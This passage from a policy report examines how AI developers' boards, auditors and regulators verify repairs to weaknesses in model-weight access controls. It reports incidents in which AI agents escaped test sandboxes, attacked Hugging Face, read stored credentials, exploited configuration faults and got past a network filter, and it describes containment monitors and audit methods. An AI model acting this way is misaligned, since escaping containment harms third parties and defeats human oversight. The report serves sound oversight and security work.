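- How does the company know? A tester from outside the storage team repeated the query on day 44.
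- Which promises has management broken? The original date was day 30 and the extension ended on day 40. Management now proposes day 70.
- Who disagrees? The chief operating officer and the head of internal audit each state their case in a paragraph that the other may not edit.

The paper can leave out severity scores, account names and the technical details of the weakness. Directors can read it on a screen that blocks copying, and anyone who wants to check a detail can ask the tester.

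### What directors can order

The options differ mainly in how much of the weakness they leave open. The costs here are invented.

| Order | In this case | Cost | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Pay for people to watch the 12 accounts around the clock | $200,000 | All 12 accounts until day 70, but under watch |
| Restricted access | Keep only the four accounts that the run can't do without | A day's work | Four accounts until day 70 |
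| Delayed training | Remove all 12 accounts and pause the run for five days while engineers move the settings files | $3 million in idle computing | None of the 12 accounts |
| Delayed release | Forbid release of the model until the finding closes | Lost sales if the launch slips | All 12 accounts until day 70 |
| Time-limited risk acceptance | Let the accounts keep their access until day 70, with the daily limit in force | Nothing at first | All 12 accounts until day 70 |

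Delaying the release does little to protect these weights, because the 12 accounts can already read them. A delay would help more if the weakness were in the servers that will run the public service, since a release puts new copies of the weights there. Delaying also gives the company's sales staff a reason to want the repair finished.

A rough calculation can show directors how much harm a theft would have to do to justify the pause. Suppose, as before, that each account has a one in a thousand chance of being compromised in a year. Over the 25 days from the meeting to day 70, the chance that at least one of the 12 is compromised is about 0.08 percent. Even if every compromise led to a theft, the pause would be worth its $3 million cost only if a theft did at least $3.65 billion of harm. If the true risk were ten times higher, the figure would be $365 million. Nobody can reliably estimate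 the risk for weights, but the calculation lets directors debate the chance of a theft and the harm it would do, rather than whether the risk is "acceptable". Much of the harm from a stolen model might fall on people outside the company, so directors who count only the company's own losses will accept too much risk.

Here the committee might reasonably combine two of the orders. It would cut the 12 accounts to four, accept the risk from those four until day 70, and halve their daily limit, which the company had already lowered to 100 megabytes on day 30. In the worst case, each account could then have taken 32.75 gigabytes by day 70, so an attacker would still need all four to reach 100 gigabytes. Under the 100-megabyte limit, three accounts would have been enough from day 64.

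The record should state who voted for this, who dissented and why. It should also list the conditions: the four permissions expire automatically on day 70, a tester confirms that on day 71, and the acceptance ends early if an alert reveals an unexplained read or new tests show the model is more dangerous than the directors were told. The finding stays open in every report until the retest. Any renewal needs a new paper and a new vote, because otherwise management could keep extending the acceptance on its own.

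### What OpenAI's committee is promised

Of the large developers, OpenAI has published the most about a board committee for security. OpenAI is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and a nonprofit foundation controls it. The foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the committee's powers, along with the other terms on which the state agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring.

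The committee effectively has a right of approval over OpenAI's actions on safety and security. It can require safeguards and halt a release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. On these matters, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Under that rule, the committee could not refuse a $3 million pause merely to protect profits.

The chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. The chair also receives everything regularly shared with that board, plus any other information the board receives about AI safety and security. But this promise doesn't entitle the chair to a finding that executives haven't told the board about.

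In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI promised the committee briefings on safety evaluations before major releases, and reports on technical assessments and post-release monitoring. It also promised regular contact with the safety and security teams. This may be the most useful commitment for protecting access to weights, because engineers could raise a problem that executives had left out of a briefing. Neither document promises the committee a list of open security findings.

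Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, reports on security assessments go to "OpenAI leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. The same person makes the final decision to accept any remaining risk. The committee can demand reports and the board can reverse a decision, but they first have to know that there is something to ask about. These rules may change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting the framework.

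A director can base questions on the company's other public promises. For example, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, May 2026) lists encryption, approval by several people and detailed logging among the company's protections for unreleased weights. The director could ask for every open finding on each of these protections, with its original due date.

Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a 2026 court case that it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed and had caused other delays by asking for more data. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, quotes this testimony but finds no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time, has its own staff.

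The campaign also asks what the committee knew before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing on 7 July, and the attack followed within days. The agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's internal systems and read hundreds of stored credentials. If OpenAI had treated the June activity as a finding and the crash as a recurrence, the reopened-finding trigger would have required someone outside the testing team to decide whether to resume the tests, though that person might still have allowed them.

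Independence is a further problem, because nine of the ten directors listed by Not For Private Gain sat on both the foundation's and the company's boards. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reports a condition that at least two foundation directors, including the committee's chair, must be off the company's board within a year. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, announced in September in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he was joining the foundation's board and the committee. According to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so his appointment appears to meet Delaware's condition.

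### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic has a board of directors and a Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect some of its directors, eventually a majority. In its 2023 description of the trust, Anthropic said it would notify the trustees of certain actions that could significantly alter the company, but a team having more permissions than it needs would not qualify.

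The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, required more reporting to the board. The officer in charge of the policy had to update directors regularly on substantial cases of noncompliance, and reports about that officer's own conduct had to have a route to one or more directors. Other developers could apply the second requirement to any executive responsible for the systems under review.

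Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, so the directors with final authority sit on Alphabet's board. The 2025 versions of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refer its plans for dangerous capabilities to internal councils. Meta's February 2025 Frontier AI Framework leaves decisions about risky models to a leadership team. The boards of Alphabet and Meta each have an audit committee that oversees cybersecurity, and US securities rules require both companies to describe in their annual reports how directors learn about cybersecurity risks. These arrangements cover the security of very large businesses, so a director could attend every briefing without hearing about the access list for a particular model.

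### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI until April 2024, gave his account that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that in 2023 he wrote an internal memo arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign states from stealing its weights and research secrets. Several colleagues and some leaders called it helpful. After a serious security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to some board members, and human resources gave him a formal warning for doing so. He said that when OpenAI dismissed him, it told him the memo was why it was firing him instead of warning him again.

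OpenAI disputes Aschenbrenner's account. Press reports in April 2024 said it had dismissed him for leaking information. Aschenbrenner replied that he had shared a planning document with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. In July 2024, OpenAI told the New York Times that his security concerns had not led to his departure and that it disagreed with his description of its security. It added that it had dealt with an earlier break-in and told its board about it before he joined. Aschenbrenner says the incident he described happened after he wrote the memo, so he and OpenAI may be referring to different incidents.

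Outsiders can't determine why Aschenbrenner lost his job, but the dispute about the warning shows what a written procedure would change. If the company had a rule assigning a director to receive disputed security concerns, sending the memo to that director would have been routine, and warning him for it would have broken the rules. The procedure would also have required Aschenbrenner to turn any general argument about weak security into testable findings before sending it. The memo may have contained such findings, but OpenAI hasn't published it.

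### Silicon Valley Bank's open findings

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, failed in March 2023 after customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a day. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the review that its supervisor, the Federal Reserve, published that April.

The review found that management had not given the bank's directors adequate information about the bank's risks, and that the directors had not held management accountable for them. The bank had exceeded its internal limits on interest-rate risk for years. At one point, it changed the assumptions in its model so that the risk looked smaller, much as an AI developer might lower a finding's severity rating instead of fixing the weakness. The review also found that the Federal Reserve's own supervisors had identified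 many of the problems but had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly.

The bank's case supports escalation with deadlines, because 31 findings had reached people with the power to act and were still open. The case is weaker evidence that a longer list would have helped the directors. Only some of the findings concerned the interest-rate losses and the run on deposits that caused the bank to fail, and a director who saw only the total would not have known which findings mattered most. A board that oversees the security of model weights should see the few most dangerous findings individually, with the number of days each is overdue.

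### Where an employee can go if the board does nothing

An employee may know that a dangerous finding never reached the directors, or that it is still unresolved after they saw it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets any employee raise concerns about violations of the framework through an internal policy, and OpenAI promises to track and investigate those concerns appropriately. This is a reasonable first step unless the people who run the process also suppressed the finding.

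California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives some employees a stronger route to the board. Large frontier developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. At least once a quarter, they must also share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. An executive therefore can't lawfully stop such a report from reaching the board.

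The same law protects employees who go to the state's attorney general or a federal authority, but it covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They also need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken that law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A security engineer who tests access to a dangerous model's weights may well qualify, but a storage engineer who merely notices 12 surplus accounts may not, and should get legal advice before reporting them.

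The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the European Commission's AI Office runs a confidential reporting tool.

An employee who reports outside the company also has to avoid spreading details that would help an attacker. US trade-secret law protects confidential disclosures to government officials or a lawyer if they are made solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, but it doesn't protect social media posts. A first report can give the finding's number, severity and original due date, and the decisions made about it, without naming accounts or explaining how to exploit the weakness. An investigator who needs those details can ask for them over a secure channel.

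## What outsiders can establish about repairs at AI developers today

People outside an AI developer usually can't see its security findings, let alone retest the repairs. They have to rely on leaks, the company's own publications, and the few assessors it lets in. All three produced evidence in 2026, but very little of it concerned who can read the weights.

### The Financial Times ratings

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, citing security assessments and two unnamed people. Reuters could not verify the report and got no immediate reply from either company, according to Daily Sabah.

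Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' security, went slightly further, telling the Financial Times that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Free Press Journal, 2026). *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter attacksurfaceai, had already placed frontier developers broadly at SL3. These accounts agree, but they may all draw on the same few assessments or conversations, so they don't count as three separate confirmations.

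ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports the companies' replies. Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models is a national security matter on which government and industry must cooperate. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. In ProtoThema's paraphrase, neither company disputes the rating or mentions a particular weakness or repair.

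A rating like this can't confirm that a company has fixed anything. A company that meets 261 of RAND's 262 controls for SL3 falls below SL3, and so does one that meets 150. A developer could therefore close the 180-account finding, or let it reopen, without changing its rating. The press accounts also don't identify the assessors, the date of their work or the version of RAND's scale they used.

The rating is more useful as a check on broad claims. If a company announces that its weights are secure, a reader can ask which attackers they are secure against. Rosen says that to reach a higher level, developers would have to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control over suppliers and restrict what employees can access, all of which could slow work on new models. A company under that pressure has a reason to describe a weakness as fixed before it fully is.

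### What Anthropic concedes in its August risk report

Anthropic publishes risk reports, which assess the dangers its models pose and the measures that reduce them. According to Free Press Journal, Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders or against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques. The company also said that it was investing in stronger safeguards and that no leading developer had reached the required level of security.

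Anthropic's admission is better evidence than the anonymous rating because the company had little to gain from it. The two are also consistent, since RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders and a weakness against sophisticated ones could by itself put a company just below that level.

However, the admission is much less precise than a finding. It doesn't identify the accounts or systems involved, and "investing in stronger safeguards" describes a planned repair but gives no date. Other developers may well have the same problem, but that has no bearing on whether Anthropic has solved its own. The company also concedes that its offline monitoring, which reviews activity after the fact, doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters, so any later search for past misuse would have the same gaps.

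The report describes one specific weakness in access control, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* summarises it. In April 2026, an outsider tipped off Anthropic, which confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets a program use a model. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. Nobody took weights or customer data.

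Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day, but the route had been open for several weeks. Even if "several" means only three, the 90 minutes were about 0.3 percent of the time the contractors could have used it. A company can report a fast repair even if it took weeks to notice the weakness, and Anthropic needed an outsider's help to notice this one. The Next Web's account doesn't mention a retest, so the public evidence doesn't show that the repair worked.

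Anthropic has revised its published assessments when they turned out too favourable. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the August edition raised the company's estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". That is a reason to take the reports seriously, although Anthropic is still assessing itself.

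### The repairs that followed the summer's incidents

The repairs with the most public detail in 2026 followed incidents in which AI models attacked real computer systems during tests. These incidents concerned containment, the measures that keep a model inside its test environment, rather than the theft of weights. They still show how developers announce a repair and what can happen afterwards.

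| Weakness | Stated repair | Who checked the repair | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: outside testers ran models in an environment with internet access left open by mistake | Isolation checked before every test, clearer limits for the model, monitoring that can stop a run | Anthropic, which also planned a review with METR | Anthropic resumed the tests; Reuters reported in September that it had disclosed a further incident |
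| Anthropic: faults in the set-up of its own test environments | Stronger isolation for the riskiest tests | Anthropic, partly by having its models try to escape | Some faults were still awaiting repair on 31 August |
| OpenAI: agents escaped a closed environment and attacked Hugging Face | Pauses in training, and stricter controls before work resumed | METR studied the agents' behaviour rather than the repair | On 20 September, an agent got past a network filter |

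METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The further Anthropic incident may have happened before the repairs, so it isn't necessarily a recurrence.

Anthropic described its own repairs in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). The company admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It then built an automated monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It also searched the transcripts of recent internal tests. In the tests that ran inside its own sandbox tools, it found no model breaking out to reach resources it shouldn't, but it found several configuration faults that models had used. When it published the post, it had resumed the internal tests and was still working on those faults.

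Readers can tell what Anthropic had done by then from what it still intended to do. The monitor was running and the riskiest test environments had moved. Some training environments were still paused for manual review, and Anthropic was still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection. For outside testers, the repair was a set of practices that Anthropic had asked them to commit to. Such a commitment shows what a partner intends to do, but someone still has to check each partner's environment.

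Anthropic began searching for earlier incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office notes that the earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. The office argues that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic's post lends this some support, since the company writes that it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests had finished.

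The same post gives an example of people closing findings wrongly. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments as faulty and required their owners to fix them before using them again. Even so, human reviewers dismissed some of the automated warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in use for longer than they should have. Anthropic says it is tightening the rules for dismissing a warning. These faults were in training, but reviewers could just as easily dismiss a warning about a permission that looks harmless.

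OpenAI's repairs were tested more visibly. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its September post "Path to Astra". On 20 September, 23 days after that run began, an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused other work in which its most capable models use tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

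Whether the September incident counts as a recurrence depends on how OpenAI worded the original finding. Anthropic's post attributes the July escape to a previously unknown software flaw, and the agent in September used a different route. If the finding was "this software has a flaw", the repair may have held and the September incident was a new weakness. If it was "agents can reach the internet from an environment that should be closed", the same weakness had recurred within weeks. The second wording describes what the public cares about. A company that uses the first can truthfully report many successful repairs while agents continue to escape.

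OpenAI's agents read hundreds of the company's stored credentials in July. An outsider should also ask whether any of those credentials could give access to a copy of the weights, whether OpenAI has replaced the credentials, and how they were used in the meantime, according to the logs.

### Anthropic's work on access to weights

In its post, Anthropic reports that its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences in early April 2026, before the incidents came to light. The company says it reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Standing access is permission that an account has all the time, rather than only for a particular task. Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, required internal services to verify each other's identity, and retired old configurations.

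These measures are sensible, and several match RAND's recommendations. For example, blocking outgoing traffic by default should make it harder to move a very large file off a cluster. But an exception for one approved destination could be enough for a thief to get the file out, and Anthropic doesn't describe the exceptions.

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set "strict exit criteria" that each team had to meet before returning to its usual projects. By early summer, most teams had met them, but some had not. Without seeing the criteria, an outsider can't tell whether a team had to pass a test or only finish a list of tasks.

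Anthropic writes that the effort missed evaluations, especially those that third parties ran. A thorough repair can therefore leave out the place where the next problem occurs. With weights, a company might similarly reduce standing access throughout its own clusters but overlook a copy at a cloud partner.

### When the standard changes and the security doesn't

A developer can also close a gap by changing the requirement. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has used the company's own AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which don't correspond to RAND's security levels. The October 2024 version of the ASL-3 security standard required Anthropic to protect its weights from listed kinds of attacker, including its own employees.

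On 14 May 2025 (the date given in the changelog of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, 2026), Anthropic revised its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against "sophisticated insiders" or insiders working for a foreign state. Sophisticated insiders are employees who have, or can obtain, lasting access to systems that process the weights. Eight days later, Anthropic announced that it was applying ASL-3 protections to its new model Claude Opus 4. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that the exclusion could cover a large part of the company's technical staff.

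Suppose a reviewer had found in early May that a particular group of engineers could copy the weights unnoticed. That would have been a failure under the old text, but after 14 May it might not have been, even though those engineers could still do it.

Such a change can be defended. Stopping a skilled employee who has a legitimate reason to work with the weights is far harder than stopping an ordinary criminal, and a standard that nobody can meet gives engineers little guidance. Publishing the exclusion is also more honest than claiming a protection that doesn't exist. But fifteen months after the requirement was dropped, Anthropic's August risk report still listed sophisticated insiders among the attackers its security could not adequately counter.

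The policy changed much more in February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0. The new text separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the industry. According to Semafor, Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company said it made the changes because governments had been slow to act on AI safety and one company might be unable to meet the higher levels alone. It cited RAND's judgment that protection against the most capable states was not yet possible and would require help from national security agencies.

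Zvi Mowshowitz responded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a later post on the August report, he argues that the bar for changing the rules should be much higher, especially when a company changes them because of something about to happen.

Anthropic's argument is strongest for the highest security levels, where RAND's own experts doubted that anything would work. It is weaker for insiders at ASL-3, because SL3 is meant to stop insiders and RAND thinks a developer could put SL3's controls in place within a year. A developer has reason to change a requirement that nobody can meet yet, but if it just hasn't finished the work, it has reason to keep the finding open and set a new date.

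Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Frequent revision isn't suspicious in a young field, but it makes claims such as "we comply with our policy" hard to interpret. Each finding should therefore include the requirement's full text, version and date. If the requirement later changes, the finding should be marked "requirement withdrawn", with the reason, so that nobody counts it as a repair.

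### Which kind of audit could confirm a repair

An outside assessor with good access could settle many of these doubts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit supports. The levels rate the audit, not the company's security, so a company with terrible security could receive a very reliable AAL-3 report documenting its weaknesses. The last column of the table below applies the levels to the invented 180-account finding.

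| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor relies on | Could it confirm the repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Tests of one AI system through an interface, and largely the company's word for the rest | No. It could compare the claim with the paperwork |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Direct evidence from samples, internal records and interviews | Yes, for the systems in the sample, if the company is honest |
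| AAL-3, high | Several years; millions a year | Access to any system or decision, with continuous monitoring | Yes, and it could also show that the repair lasts |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; millions a year | Tamper-evident records, checks on hardware, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Yes, even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors |

At AAL-1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value, and their conclusions go out of date quickly. The typical test at this level, in which an evaluator sends questions to a model for a few weeks, can't show who is able to copy the model's weights.

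AAL-2 is the lowest level that could confirm the repair, because auditors at that level rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. Brundage and colleagues expect such an audit to catch negligence, gaps between policy and practice, and failures of basic security controls. It would miss problems in systems outside the sample, so for weights the auditor should test every known storage location.

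An AAL-3 audit would be better at catching a repair that fails later, because the auditors monitor changes for years. Brundage and colleagues want a certificate to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse when one of them changes. In the case of the 180 accounts, replacing the storage system would suspend the certificate until someone repeated the tests.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but both dates were uncertain and depended on large investments starting soon. The cost estimates are just as uncertain. Without waiting for any of this, a developer can hire a penetration-testing firm to attack a single repaired control, which should cost much less than auditing the whole company. The result of such a narrow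 test may be correct but still misleading. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company whose public service is well protected while its store of weights is comparatively exposed.

Brundage and colleagues expect the auditor and the company to work together in these audits, with the company able to fix problems before the results come out. This gets weaknesses repaired sooner, but anyone counting repairs from the final report may never learn that those weaknesses existed. Auditors should list the weaknesses that the company repaired during the audit, at least by number and severity, along with the test that each repair passed.

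How much an auditor needs to see can partly be tested by experiment. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied how far an auditor could see into a model, how many queries the auditor could make, and how much computing power the auditor's own program had, then measured how well the audit worked on three tasks. More queries and computing power helped more than a deeper view when estimating whether a model treats two groups differently. For detecting lies by language models, most of the benefit came from the visible hidden layer closest to the model's output.

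None of the tasks involved the security of weights, but one resembles checking a repair. The researchers trained 1,500 small models and had an auditing program decide whether a developer had reported a model's real answer to a query or its answer to a different input. Access to the model's internal activity made the difference, because a developer can easily swap one answer for another, but it is much harder to fake several layers of activity to match the false answer.

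The same reasoning probably applies to access controls, although nobody has measured it there. An employee can edit a list of permissions in a minute, but it takes much more work to make a false list agree with the login records, the key management system's log and a live attempt to read a decoy file. An assessor with a week should therefore ask for several kinds of record about the main store of weights before asking for more spreadsheets of the same kind.

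### The terms that assessors get

The assessors who have entered AI companies so far have worked under tight limits. After the attack on Hugging Face, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices for METR's investigation, according to Goyal and colleagues. They could investigate seven questions agreed in advance but couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

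Six days may be enough to learn a good deal about one incident, although the tester in the invented case needed about ten for a single finding. A fixed list of questions is a more serious limit than time. The most important new finding from the retest of the 180 accounts, that six administrators could give themselves access, fell outside the agreed criterion. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to change the scope as they learn more, and to draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason.

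Anthropic planned its own review with METR after the July incidents. In September, it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on embedded evaluation, in which outside assessors work inside the company. ProtoThema reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, supports giving independent evaluators access to internal systems to judge what the models can do and how well the safeguards work. "Safeguards" might include the protection of stored weights or mean only the filters on a model's answers.

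An embedded assessor who is still at the company three months later can check a repair by rerunning a query, without negotiating a new contract. But Goyal and colleagues point out that a small group of insiders with deep access may be less independent than a larger number of outsiders with limited access. Assessors who depend on the company for access, and perhaps for their next contract, may hesitate to reopen a finding that everyone around them considers closed.

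Anthropic's policy offers another route, an outside review of a risk report. According to Anthropic, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request such a review since April 2026 and must approve the company's choice of reviewers. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the security of model weights, so a review could cover that subject without any new agreement.

| Arrangement | Does it cover the storage of weights? | Does it provide for a return visit? |
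|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, August 2026 | No, it studied the agents' behaviour | Not in the terms that Goyal and colleagues describe |
| METR's planned review at Anthropic | Not as announced, since it concerns the incidents | Not as announced |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Unclear | Possibly, if the assessors stay |
| Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports | It could | Only if the trust or the company asks for another review |

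Verifying a repair to the controls on access to weights requires a test of the storage itself and a second test some months later. None of these arrangements clearly provides for both.

In October, Reuters reported that the companies and their assessors were also fighting over what to make public, even as the industry called for independent review. Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping unrepaired weaknesses secret. But if a company may remove anything that isn't already public from an assessor's report, it can also remove the conclusion that a repair failed.

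Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the board, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. The company may correct factual errors, and its objections stay on the record. For repairs, a workable contract could let the company remove technical details but not the assessor's conclusion, the test date, the limits on the assessor's access or the fact that it removed something. Customers and insurers would learn a lot from a sentence such as "Two of nine repairs failed their retest in November", which would be of very little use to a thief.

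### A checklist for reading a claim that a weakness is fixed

The checklist below uses Anthropic's statement that it reduced standing access to systems containing weights. This is a good example because it is one of the more specific public claims about weights and the company may have better answers in its private records. Some answers, such as account names, should stay secret, but counts, dates and the name of the testing firm rarely need to. If a company leaves those out, it is sensible to treat its claim as a statement by management and ask for the missing details.

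| Question | What a good answer includes | What Anthropic published |
|---|---|---|
| What was wrong? | The requirement, and how far the company fell short | Too many standing permissions, by implication; no requirement or count |
| What does "fixed" mean here? | Whether the repair is planned, made or tested, or whether an executive accepted the risk | A reduction, without the number of accounts before or after |
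| Which copies does it cover? | Backups, research copies and partners' systems, or a list of what it leaves out | Systems that contain weights; nothing specific about partners |
| Can people get the access back? | Who can grant it, for how long, and who approves | Nothing about temporary access |
| Who tested it? | A named tester outside the team that made the repair, and what the tester tried | No tester |
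| Did anyone use the weakness first? | The period that the log search covered, and any gaps | No search of past logs for this weakness |
| Did the requirement change? | The version that applied when the reviewer found the weakness | No requirement to compare |
| What is still open? | The number of unfinished repairs, with original due dates | Most teams met their exit criteria; no count of the others |
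| Has anyone checked again? | The date and result of a later test, including any recurrence | No later check |
| What could the assessor not see or publish? | The limits on access, and a note of every redaction | No assessor for this work |

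## Who can legally demand proof of a repair

AI developers invited the assessors who examined them in 2026 and agreed to the terms of the examinations. Some public authorities can require an examination. The strongest such power is statutory audit authority, which lets officials examine a company's systems and records without its consent.

Suppose an authority hears about the 180 accounts and wants to know whether the surplus access is gone. The table shows whether it can enter the developer's premises or inspect its systems, demand documents, order the developer to complete the repair, and return months later to check. "By agreement" means that the developer can refuse without breaking the law.

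| Authority | Enter or inspect? | Demand documents? | Order a repair? | Return to check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | By agreement | By agreement | No | By agreement |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Not routinely | Yes | Yes, through a settlement, an order or a court | Yes, usually through a private assessor |
| US Congress | No | Yes | Only by passing a law | Yes, by questioning the company again |
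| US Commerce Department, under export controls | Export records only | Yes, about exports | It can stop access, but has no general power over repairs | Yes, while the restriction lasts |
| California | No | Yes, in an investigation | Not directly | Not routinely |
| New York, from January 2027 | Depends on rules the state has yet to write | Same | Same | Same |
| Illinois, from January 2028 | A private auditor sees the company's materials | The auditor can; the state gets a redacted report | Not directly | At the next annual audit |
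| European Commission | The model, but not the premises | Yes | Yes, under conditions | Yes |
| National cybersecurity authorities in the EU, over cloud and data centre companies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement | By agreement | No | By agreement |

Most authorities with compulsory powers can demand documents, such as the change ticket, the list of permissions and the tester's report. Testing the repair itself means trying to log in to the live system with the removed accounts. Only the European cybersecurity authorities have a clear right to inspect systems in this way, and they supervise an AI developer only if it, or the partner holding its weights, counts as a cloud or data centre company.

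### Federal reviews that depend on consent

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of NIST and isn't a regulator. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release. This testing measures what a model can do and has little bearing on who can copy it. A developer can end its agreement without breaking the law, though it would lose some expert testing and perhaps some goodwill in Washington.

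President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, didn't change this. It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer may ask the government whether its model qualifies, and may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. That access is subject to requirements on cybersecurity and insider risk, but the order doesn't provide for inspecting the developer's own storage.

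According to Roll Call, the administration reportedly considered mandatory reviews and then dropped the idea. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. This is narrower than a ban on licensing. The order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, and Congress can still create new ones.

Outsiders can't check whether the framework covers the security of weights. In August, the administration told a handful of companies that it would not publish the framework, according to Semafor. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". If he is right, a company may feel unable to refuse, but there is still no published standard for testing a repair.

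### Federal powers that come close to an audit

No federal statute gives an agency routine authority to audit how frontier developers protect their weights. A check of the main candidate statutes supports this, although some existing powers are broader than that statement suggests.

On paper, the Defense Production Act comes closest to authorizing demands for proof of a repair. It allows the president to demand reports and to inspect a company's records, premises and property when necessary to administer the Act. In October 2023, President Biden used it to require developers of the largest models to report how they protected their weights, physically and against hackers. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. No president has used the Act for scheduled inspections of stored weights, and a developer would probably challenge the first one in court. Congress also has to renew most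 of the Act periodically.

The US government's most forceful intervention of 2026 used export controls. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends controlled technology abroad, and showing that technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence and security research institute RUSI, quotes the letter's instruction to "suspend all access" to the models "by any foreign national". This applied inside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

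Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days earlier. RUSI attributes the letter partly to a disagreement over a perceived jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safety limits). Anthropic suspended access for every customer because suspending it only for foreign nationals would have been difficult.

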